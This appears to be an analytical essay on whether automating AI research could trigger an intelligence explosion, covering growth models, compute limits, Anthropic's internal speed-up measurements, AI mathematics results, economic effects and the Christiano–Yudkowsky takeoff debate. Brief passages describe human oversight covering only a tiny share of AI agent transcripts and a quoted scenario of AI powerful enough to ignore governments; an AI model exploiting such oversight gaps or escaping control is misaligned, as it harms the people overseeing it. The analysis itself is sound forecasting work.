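| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a trillionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 6.2 years | about 1,350 years |
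| 1 | 1 | 2.5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | just under 10 months | just over 10 months |

A small difference in r has a fairly small effect at first and a very large one later. The value of r also doesn't indicate how fast the process starts. If AI researchers, from their first day, made progress ten times as fast as people, an r of 0.8 would still allow a period of very rapid progress before it faded.

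Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software has probably improved faster, which would put r above 1. It suggests that the first systems able to automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, even with fixed computing power. But estimates vary a lot by field, with published central values such as 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Most of the ranges around these values include 1.

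These figures come from periods when the number of researchers grew over years. AI could add a huge number of researchers within months, and they might get in each other's way. Epoch AI raises this concern in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Past researchers also duplicated each other's work, so an r estimated from their record already accounts for some of this effect. The threshold therefore stays at 1, but the acceleration is weaker. With the duplication factor of 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, each doubling at r = 1.2 takes 0.92 times as long as the last. If only a fixed number of researchers can usefully work at once, the acceleration would eventually stop.

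### How long each round takes

In the row for r = 1.2, the last of the roughly forty doublings takes about a day, but developers currently need about three months to train a new model. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that most models of self-improvement overlook this delay. He calls it the generation time, meaning the time it takes to complete one cycle of self-improvement.

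He compares feedback in AI research to feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to return, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are too short to notice, so an equation for smooth growth describes the volume well enough. In AI research, each step may last months, so such an equation can mislead.

The simple formula implies that when r is above 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that this can't happen if each round takes at least some minimum time, however large the gain per round. He illustrates this with an example by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Suppose researchers who run on computers double the speed of computers in two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months,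 and so on. Infinitely many doublings fit into four years only because the rounds shrink towards zero.

Growth can still be faster than exponential without a singularity, and Ord regards that as the default outcome of a strong feedback loop. But if developers can replace the AIs that do the research only once every three months, the trillionfold gain at r = 1.2 takes nearly five years instead of 2.3. AI might shorten the training time, though Ord thinks it would eventually reach a minimum. He finds it plausible that growth speeds up as AI takes over from people, settles at a fast but steady rate, and levels off when there is little left to improve.

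He adds that nobody can recognise a coming singularity from a few months of data. If some measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially but need not be heading for infinity.

### Doing more tasks, and getting more from each chip

In the formula for r, more AI labour is also equivalent to better AI labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separately measures capability, which is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much work a unit of computing power gets done on those tasks.

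A software explosion needs AI to become both more efficient and more capable. If only efficiency improves, AI can do its own tasks with almost no compute, but the tasks that still need people slow research down, much as weak links slow the economy in Jones and Tonetti's model. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the amount of AI labor doesn't grow. A company with enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers still has 10,000 of them, now spread over more tasks.

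Tadepalli therefore calculates two returns. The efficiency return is the r of the simple formula. The capability return is how many times the limit set by the remaining human tasks doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Both have to be above 1, and in the long run the smaller one determines the pace.

He estimates that gains in software efficiency multiply the work the same computing power can do by about 2.5 each year. Research staff at leading developers have grown about 2.4-fold a year. Measured in doublings per year, the first growth rate is 1.07 times the second.

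To estimate the capability return, Tadepalli starts from a measure by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR records how long skilled people need for the longest tasks that a model completes half the time, and this length has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He counts only the software share, because a software explosion would have to happen without more computing power. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gives a capability return of 3.45.

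Both figures are very uncertain. The 95% interval is 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the ranges of his inputs:

| Returns above 1 | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (a software explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect the published evidence, which is weak. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. One of his sources estimates a yearly gain of 3.2 times, while another finds only about 9% that doesn't depend on ever-larger models. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

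Even if an explosion happens, it might build up gradually. Ignoring training time, the simple formula gives 4.7 years for a trillionfold gain at r = 1.07, which is about half as long as at r = 1 but twice as long as at r = 1.2. In Tadepalli's model, lowering the efficiency return by only about 6% would rule out an explosion.

The model leaves out some things that would make an explosion more likely. In the model, AI never takes over the last human tasks, and there is no separate term for an AI with better judgement than any human about which ideas to pursue. The model also leaves out the computing power needed to train new models and test ideas, which may be the largest obstacle to an explosion. It includes only the computing power that runs the AI researchers.

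### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models and measuring how well they perform. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says an explosion is possible, but that limits on computing power or data may slow software progress.

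If thinking and experiments contribute equally to research in the simple formula, doubling the number of AI researchers without adding experiments raises output by only 41%. The return r would then have to exceed 2, instead of 1, for an explosion to occur. At r = 1.2, each doubling would take 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress would slow down.

But better software can also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If it halves the amount needed for every experiment, the same chips can run twice as many, and the original threshold of 1 applies again. Much depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If ideas that work on a small model often fail on a large one, developers have to test them at close to full size, and running small experiments with less computing power won't help much. Cunningham and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger training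 runs require more computing power for experiments.

There is little direct evidence. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily researchers and experimental computing power can replace each other, using changes in the relative prices of the two. Their estimates range from no substitution to fairly easy substitution, and Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

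A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues gives another reason for doubt. They traced a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits grow with scale accounted for a factor of about 2,700, which leaves only about 2.6 for improvements that help equally at any scale. If future improvements are similar, developers with a fixed stock of chips might run out of useful ones. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that developers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips every year. If they knew the supply was fixed, they might find different methods.

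Past values of r can't settle the dispute, because the numbers of researchers and chips increased together. Each year, staff at leading developers grew two- to threefold, while the world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. Many AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would be a new situation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies test it by randomly varying how much labour and computing power teams get. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

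Until someone does this, Tadepalli's 49% is best read as the share of cases in which AI labour could sustain an explosion if the need for experiments didn't limit progress.

### Help from other companies and the wider economy

If software alone isn't enough, improvements elsewhere might make up the difference. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better AI could help chip designers, whose chips would then help AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

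In one simple simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. So the rest of the economy may need only a little automation at the start, though its growth then speeds up as part of the explosion. The date deserves less weight than the mechanism because Ord's objection to smooth growth equations also applies here. A singularity would need rounds of improvement that take almost no time, but building a chip factory takes years.

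In a review of the economics of full automation, Trammell and Korinek find the physical loop a more dependable source of faster growth than the research loop. Machines that could do all the work of production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically by themselves. Automating research would speed this up but might not be enough alone. Their conclusion is about growth in the whole economy, so it doesn't rule out a software explosion inside one company. It fits Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill's view that an explosion becomes more likely as more of industry takes part.

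An AI company can also speed up its progress while the rest of the economy grows at its usual rate. Cunningham and colleagues note that when the company's models improve, it earns more and can buy more chips and data, which improve its models again. This is already happening. The chip and power industries have to expand, but hospitals and law courts don't have to change. Eventually the company may run short of electricity, investors' money or places to build. Local opposition helped stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

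The missing help could even come from rivals. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) measures how much further improvement each improvement leads to, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. This number is much like Yudkowsky's k. Suppose there are two companies, and each improvement leads to 0.7 of another inside the company that made it and 0.5 at its rival. Neither company could sustain an explosion by itself, because 0.7 is below 1. Across both companies, though, each improvement leads to 1.2 more, which is enough to sustain one. Leaks between developers, which shrink the leader's advantage, could therefore start an explosion that secrecy would have prevented.

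### Where the models part

The growth models of 2026 differ mostly in what they allow to change.

| Model | What drives progress | What can hold it back | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | AI does more research tasks, and does them more cheaply, on a fixed stock of chips | Whichever of the two improves too slowly | An explosion in 49% of simulations |
| Davidson and colleagues (the network model) | Other sectors' research and higher output | Ideas getting harder to find | A singularity within six years in one simulation |
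| Cunningham and colleagues | Better AI makes AI research more productive | Shortages of people, computing power or data | The loop is still too weak, but getting stronger |
| Ord | Each AI system builds a better one | The minimum time each round takes | Faster-than-exponential growth, probably without a singularity |

Some of the results conflict less than they appear to. Tadepalli asks whether recent trends would eventually be enough if they continued, while Cunningham and colleagues mainly ask whether AI's help is strong enough now.

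To answer that, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. They estimate that software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies an r of about 1. One point on the index corresponds to roughly 15% more software efficiency, so a one-point improvement has to make AI research about 15% more productive for progress to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to meet that condition.

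The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Even if AI has since made their work four times as fast, as Anthropic's engineers reported, the speedup is only about 9% per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over the whole period, and recent points have probably added more speed than early ones, so the loop could become strong enough before the average shows it.

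Passing the threshold wouldn't guarantee a general explosion. AI may help with only some parts of the research, leaving the other parts to limit overall progress. Some gains are also small at most. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can't get more than twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI learns to help with the next step.

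They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become superb at making training code faster, where a computer can check every attempt, while improving only slowly at work such as running a hospital, where good results are harder to measure. AI research would then accelerate without the rest of the economy, but the AI's lead would be mostly in building better versions of itself. That could change quickly if one of those versions discovered how to learn new kinds of work from a few examples.

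## What AI has sped up so far

By late 2026, AI was speeding up some kinds of work much more than others. At Anthropic, new models were improving about twice as fast as before. In mathematics, AI was solving famous problems within months of one another. Other scientists were saving several hours a week, and economists could barely detect AI's effect on productivity.

### More code, and what it is worth

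In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the code added to the company's codebase in September. In the third quarter, engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. TecStudio's *Claude já escreve 90% do código da Anthropic com produtividade 45x maior* (2026) describes this as a 45-fold rise in productivity, but the figure measures only the amount of code.

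Suppose writing code took 40% of the time in a research project, and AI made it 45 times as fast without changing anything else. The project would finish about 1.6 times as fast, and instant coding would barely improve on that, because the rest of the time goes on choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and checking the results. At Anthropic, human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder.

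Some of the extra code also has little value. When code takes almost no effort to produce, engineers ask for programs they would never have bothered to write, such as one that draws a chart they will look at once. For this reason, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research guessed that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

Even if researchers did all their work faster, AI progress would speed up by less, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that staff would have to work about five times as fast for progress to double. It puts the figure implied by the *AI 2027* authors' model at around eight times. Anthropic thought a doubling would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed, which would mean a gain of about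 40 times if its staff really were four times as productive.

Nobody has a good measure of how much faster the staff work. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's survey of how staff used its model provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. METR's own past research had also shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

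### The work that Claude leads

Counting tasks avoids some of the problems with counting code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part in it from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human).

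Claude "leads" a task when it takes a general request, does most of the work and leaves a person to approve the result. It led 1% of the work in March 2026, 12% in May and 26% in August, according to the website Globaia, but did none entirely by itself.

Anthropic compared Claude's ratings with its staff's. They were identical 59% of the time and within one level 97% of the time, while two employees who rated the same task gave identical ratings only 35% of the time. Claude's ratings are about as reliable as an employee's, but the scale is imprecise, and an error of one level can move a task in or out of the 26%.

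Claude can also take over a larger share of the work without making research much faster, if the tasks it takes over weren't causing delays. Epoch AI mapped 62 tasks at leading AI companies and judged that AI already leads in writing and reviewing code, producing training data and launching training runs. People still decide what to work on, which models to release and how to divide up the computing power.

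However, people can't follow most of the AI work they are directing. In August, about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and people read about 50 of them.

### Choosing experiments

If computing power limits AI research, a researcher who chooses better experiments can get more from the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended tasks, including selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. A human or AI participant described each experiment, and the same AI model always wrote and ran the code, so differences in coding ability mattered little. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one chip and 120 hours overall.

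Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they use, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration. Models now reach good results much faster, but their best results haven't improved to match.

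In a sample of 540 final submissions, none of the models had invented a new component, but none of the human experts had invented one either. The tasks may not have required it. The strongest experts' one clear advantage was recognising when a better score could be luck. They measured how much scores varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

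Real research is also messier than these tasks, which all came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The researchers also chose the problems, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can tell which problems are worth solving.

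### The overall pace at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether all this adds up to faster progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining test scores for released and unreleased models, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

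Much of this rests on Anthropic's models improving faster on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They had been gaining about 15 points a year, and since October 2025 they have gained about 29 a year. The ratio is 1.9, but estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests. Including other companies' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. That figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its rivals in 2025 and has partly been catching up, but it may be too low if those rivals had tuned their earlier models to the tests.

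METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. The *AI 2027* authors calculate that this means AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR's attribution is a judgement, and the pace of progress has nearly doubled before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was around the time developers turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and well before AI was doing much of their research.

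Anthropic's own estimate was similar, though its public wording made it sound lower. In the public version of an August document, the company said that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the document's main indicators.

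Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers. The data also can't yet show whether the company has had a one-time jump in speed or has entered a loop in which each improvement speeds up the next.

### Scientists with more ideas than they can test

AI is saving time for scientists outside AI companies too. Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, published in September 2026. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. Someone who works 40 hours a week would then finish the same work about 1.2 times as fast.

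But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. This is a small version of the social shear that Hal Finney predicted in 1998, with ideas arriving faster than people can use them. A longer list of hypotheses still has some value, since scientists can test the most promising ones first.

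AI can already do some of the work of checking research, at least where that work requires only a computer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce its results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later.

AI may speed up individual scientists more than it speeds up science as a whole. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, used a language model to identify research papers that had relied on AI. The study covers 41.3 million papers in six fields, from physics to medicine, according to Physics World. Scientists who used AI were more productive and progressed faster in their careers, but science as a whole concentrated on a narrower range of topics. Ambitious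 scientists may have been more likely to take up AI, so the tools may not account for all of the career advantage. That explanation works less well for the narrowing of topics. If many people move to the problems that AI handles well, each can publish more while fewer people work on everything else.

Laboratory work has been harder to speed up. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues followed 153 novices in a real biology laboratory. Help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of tasks. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the models dated from mid-2025, before the recent jump in *TasteVal* scores. But even a novice who knows exactly what to do can spill or contaminate a sample.

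AI has done better when it supplies the design and professionals do the laboratory work. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a job that usually needs specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets, although specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs worked, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*. At that rate, a laboratory would have to make and test about nine designs to get one that binds, and binding is only an early step towards a medicine.

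### Can people absorb what AI finds in mathematics?

Proving a theorem doesn't require a laboratory, factory or permit, so if people fall behind AI in mathematics, it will probably be because they can't check or understand its results quickly enough.

Checking a result found with AI can be very easy. The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials. It held that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map can undo the first. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that this is false in three or more dimensions. To confirm such a counterexample, a mathematician only has to calculate the determinant and find two inputs that give the same output. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that this one was extremely quick to verify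 and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Understanding why it works, the "digestion" in his title, takes longer.

Readers had to work harder on OpenAI's faster method for multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for two n-by-n matrices, so doubling n makes the job eight times as long. With OpenAI's method, published in October 2026, the number of steps grows as n^2.25, so doubling n makes the job only about 4.8 times as long. By late November outside researchers had re-proved the result, according to an article that month by Andreas Maier. Re-proving a result means building a valid argument oneself, which is better evidence of understanding than agreeing that each line of a proof follows from the last.

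Maier's article also reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the matching lower bound on 24 November. The proof shows that no method can beat an exponent of 2.25, although many researchers had expected the true value to be 2. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that checks proofs. With Lean, people can be certain that a theorem is true even if nobody understands the proof, just as trials could show that the dementia pill works without explaining how.

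People sometimes come to understand an AI's result by rewriting it. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length or cost that connects every point in a network, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Their algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the network without making random choices, solving a problem that had been open for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", which they then verified, simplified and clarified.

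Human understanding grew in all of these cases, even though AI produced the main idea. Mathematicians kept up partly because there were only a few results, each famous enough to attract experts. They could not give a thousand such results a month the same attention unless AI also simplified and explained them. A superintelligence might also produce proofs that, unlike these, are too hard for humans to understand.

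Understanding has not automatically brought better technology, either. The exponent 2.25 describes how the amount of computation grows for very large matrices, so a method with a lower exponent can still be slower at the sizes people use.

### Building AI and using it in the economy

AI has had a clearer effect on the economy through the money spent on building it than through its use. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the effect of this spending with the economic model that the US Federal Reserve uses for its forecasts. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumes that 75% of the extra spending went on imports, which don't count towards US output. On that assumption, he estimates that the extra spending raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market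 boom.

These gains come from construction, equipment orders and richer shareholders. Furman's simulation leaves out any benefit to productivity, so its gains would be the same if the finished data centres sat idle. He believes AI is beginning to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* reports a much larger estimate of AI-related investment's contribution to recent growth, from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Some of the gap may come from how the estimates treat imports. Slok's figure is also about investment, so it provides little evidence about whether AI has made anyone's work more productive.

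US productivity has grown faster in recent years, but AI is probably not the main reason. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that most of the improvement came before generative AI spread. AI's effect on productivity appears small so far, and most firms use it lightly or not at all. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that there may have been no technology boom at all, because the apparent boom disappears after adjusting for changes in working hours or in how intensively firms use their existing workers and equipment.

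Physical industry shows no sign of the industrial explosion that Davidson and Hadshar describe. Furman notes that spending on building American factories fell by 22% over the past year, after adjusting for construction costs. Nearly every kind of non-residential construction except data centres and power also fell.

### Slow spread or a local speed-up?

The measurements use different units, but the differences between them are large.

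| Area | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coding at Anthropic | Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | More than 45 times as much |
| Choosing AI experiments | Efficiency with chip time, compared with the best expert | 2.3 times |
| Improving models at Anthropic | Pace on well-defined tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times |
| Science in the US and Britain | Time saved | Nearly 7 hours a week |
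| US productivity | Growth attributable to AI | Small so far |

One explanation is that the gains spread slowly. The speed-up at Anthropic appears to have begun around October 2025, and Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026. That gave hospitals and insurers about eight months to reorganise their work around AI, whereas firms took decades to reorganise around the business computer. If so, productivity should rise as more firms use AI seriously.

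The other explanation is that the speed-up is local and will mostly stay with AI developers. They have models nobody else can use, and they know their own work better than a hospital's. But the results in mathematics don't fit this well. Khanna and his co-authors used GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI had released to the public, and the benefit went straight to their own field.

In both AI research and mathematics, results are often easy to check. A developer can run a program or score a model within hours, and a proof needs no experiment. A biologist may have to wait months to find out whether a hypothesis is right. This would explain why mathematicians outside AI companies have gained so much, and why other scientists have growing backlogs. It also suggests that wider use of AI won't speed up medicine as much as mathematics unless AI also makes experiments faster.

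Economists could test these explanations by following organisations that already use AI heavily. If their productivity keeps climbing as they reorganise, the delay was mostly due to slow diffusion. If it levels off while AI developers keep accelerating, either the remaining bottlenecks are holding these organisations back or the developers are keeping the best systems for themselves.

The effects of today's AI systems might not carry over to a superintelligence. These systems need people to choose research goals, approve results and do most laboratory work. A superintelligence could choose the goals, approve the results and direct the laboratory work, which might remove delays that now slow fields other than AI research. AI research could also pull much further ahead of those fields, because it would no longer have to wait for human decisions.

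## How the answer changes the expected speed of takeoff

If AI research accelerates while courts and hospitals keep their old pace, takeoff could be over before society has changed much. Speeding up the rest of society as well would help it adapt, but it could also shorten takeoff, because faster factories and power companies would supply AI developers too.

### Ten years of research in one

Suppose superintelligence is ten years of research away at the old pace, and AI research now runs ten times as fast. Takeoff then lasts one year. A society working at its old pace does one year's worth of adapting in that time. If AI helps its courts, firms and ministries work three times as fast, it does three years' worth, and if they work ten times as fast, it does ten years' worth.

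If the faster economy also supplies more chips, and those chips double the speed of AI research again, takeoff lasts six months. A society moving at ten times its old pace then gets five years' worth of adapting. That is half of what it would get without the extra chips, but five times what a society with no help gets from a one-year takeoff. Transfer can therefore make takeoff shorter in calendar time but slower relative to the pace of society.

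In general, the years' worth of adapting equals

D × a / s

Here D is the remaining research, measured in years at the old pace, s is how many times faster AI research runs, and a is how many times faster society adapts. Transfer gives society more time in this sense only if it multiplies a by more than it multiplies s.

| Speed of AI research | Length of takeoff | Society's pace | Adapting done |
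|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 year | Old pace | 1 year's worth |
| 10 times | 1 year | 3 times | 3 years' worth |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10 times | 10 years' worth |
| 20 times | 6 months | 10 times | 5 years' worth |
| 20 times | 6 months | 1.8 times | 11 months' worth |

In the last row, AI does half the work of adapting ten times as fast, but the other half, such as elections and public consultations, takes as long as before. Society then adapts only about 1.8 times as fast, so it gets slightly less done in six months than it would have in a year without AI's help. People could be worse prepared for a speed-up that spreads to chip factories well before parliaments than for one that stays inside the AI company.

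Nobody has a good unit for measuring adaptation, so forecasters usually measure something else. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, uses progress in physical technology. She asks how many years' worth of progress, at the old pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make each calendar year once AI could do all their scientists' intellectual work.

In the classic fast takeoff, as Cotra's post on her blog Planned Obsolescence describes it, AI improves its own software for months while physical technology barely changes. It then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. In a slow takeoff, the feedback loop also needs robots and chip factories, so physical technology is already speeding up before AI can do all the scientists' thinking. Even then, the world becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra thinks the difference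 matters because a slow takeoff might give people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with that of 2200.

### Christiano's test

The best-known test of takeoff speed, which Paul Christiano proposed in 2018, uses world output. Under this test, takeoff is slow if output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year. Output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 24 years.

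Suppose output grew by 10%, 15%, 25% and 30% in four successive years. It would slightly more than double over those four years, so takeoff would count as slow even if output doubled again the next year. If output instead grew by only 3% in each of the four years and then doubled in the fifth, takeoff would count as fast. Even a slow takeoff could, in about five years, turn an ordinary economy into one that doubles every year.

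Tom Davidson's 2023 *Takeoff speeds report* restates the test as a ratio between one doubling time and the next. If output doubles in 24 years, then 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls ratios of 4 or more fast and ratios of 2 or less slow. In 2017 Christiano's best guess was that the ratios would be about 2. The four doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios between 2 and 3, and every doubling since has had a ratio below 2. A ratio above 4 would therefore be unusual, although there may have been one around the start of farming. Davidson's best guess was a couple of ratios of 3 or 4, followed by ratios slightly below 2.

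Christiano says a slow takeoff means AI has larger effects sooner. He expects weaker AI to be useful enough to transform the economy before superintelligence arrives, whereas in a fast takeoff the world looks fairly normal until shortly before it arrives. Yudkowsky objected that this comparison treats the arrival of superintelligence as a fixed date. He argued that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect it to happen later, so they also expect large effects later, measured from today.

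Davidson's model suggests that a slower takeoff can go with either earlier or later human-level AI. If two people agree on how hard human-level AI is to build, the one who expects a slower takeoff should expect human-level AI earlier, because useful weaker systems speed up the remaining research. In the model, making takeoff two years shorter delays human-level AI by about three years. But people also disagree about how hard it is to build. If it is easy, it comes sooner and takeoff is faster, because a moderately useful system doesn't need much improvement before it can do everything.

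### What Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the test in an online chat. Yudkowsky was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, as long as an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as a one-year doubling. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died.

One of his two main reasons was regulation. Researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly help. Similarly, perfect machine translation would not let people work in countries that refused them visas. He thought extra cleverness would have little effect on the economy until there was enough of it to get around the rules. He therefore expected world output to stay on trend until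 an AI was powerful enough to ignore governments.

Christiano replied that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, chips, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some governments might block all this, but doubted that every government would. Yudkowsky answered that rich countries are remarkably consistent in making the same mistakes. For example, he said, all of them reject open borders. Christiano also pointed out that AI could matter to the economy before most firms used it. Google alone was about 1% of the US economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10–20%.

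So far, investment in data centres has been heavy, but AI's effect on productivity still appears small. The investment is closer to what Christiano expected, and the output is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. The small effect doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's explanation, since slow reorganisation inside firms would produce the same result even without regulation.

Yudkowsky's other reason was that feedback can turn gradual progress into a sudden jump. Christiano had written that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear reaction dies away if each fission triggers an average of 0.999 more, but grows without limit if it triggers 1.001. In his view, the mediocre AI would come first, but perhaps only a month or an hour before the great one.

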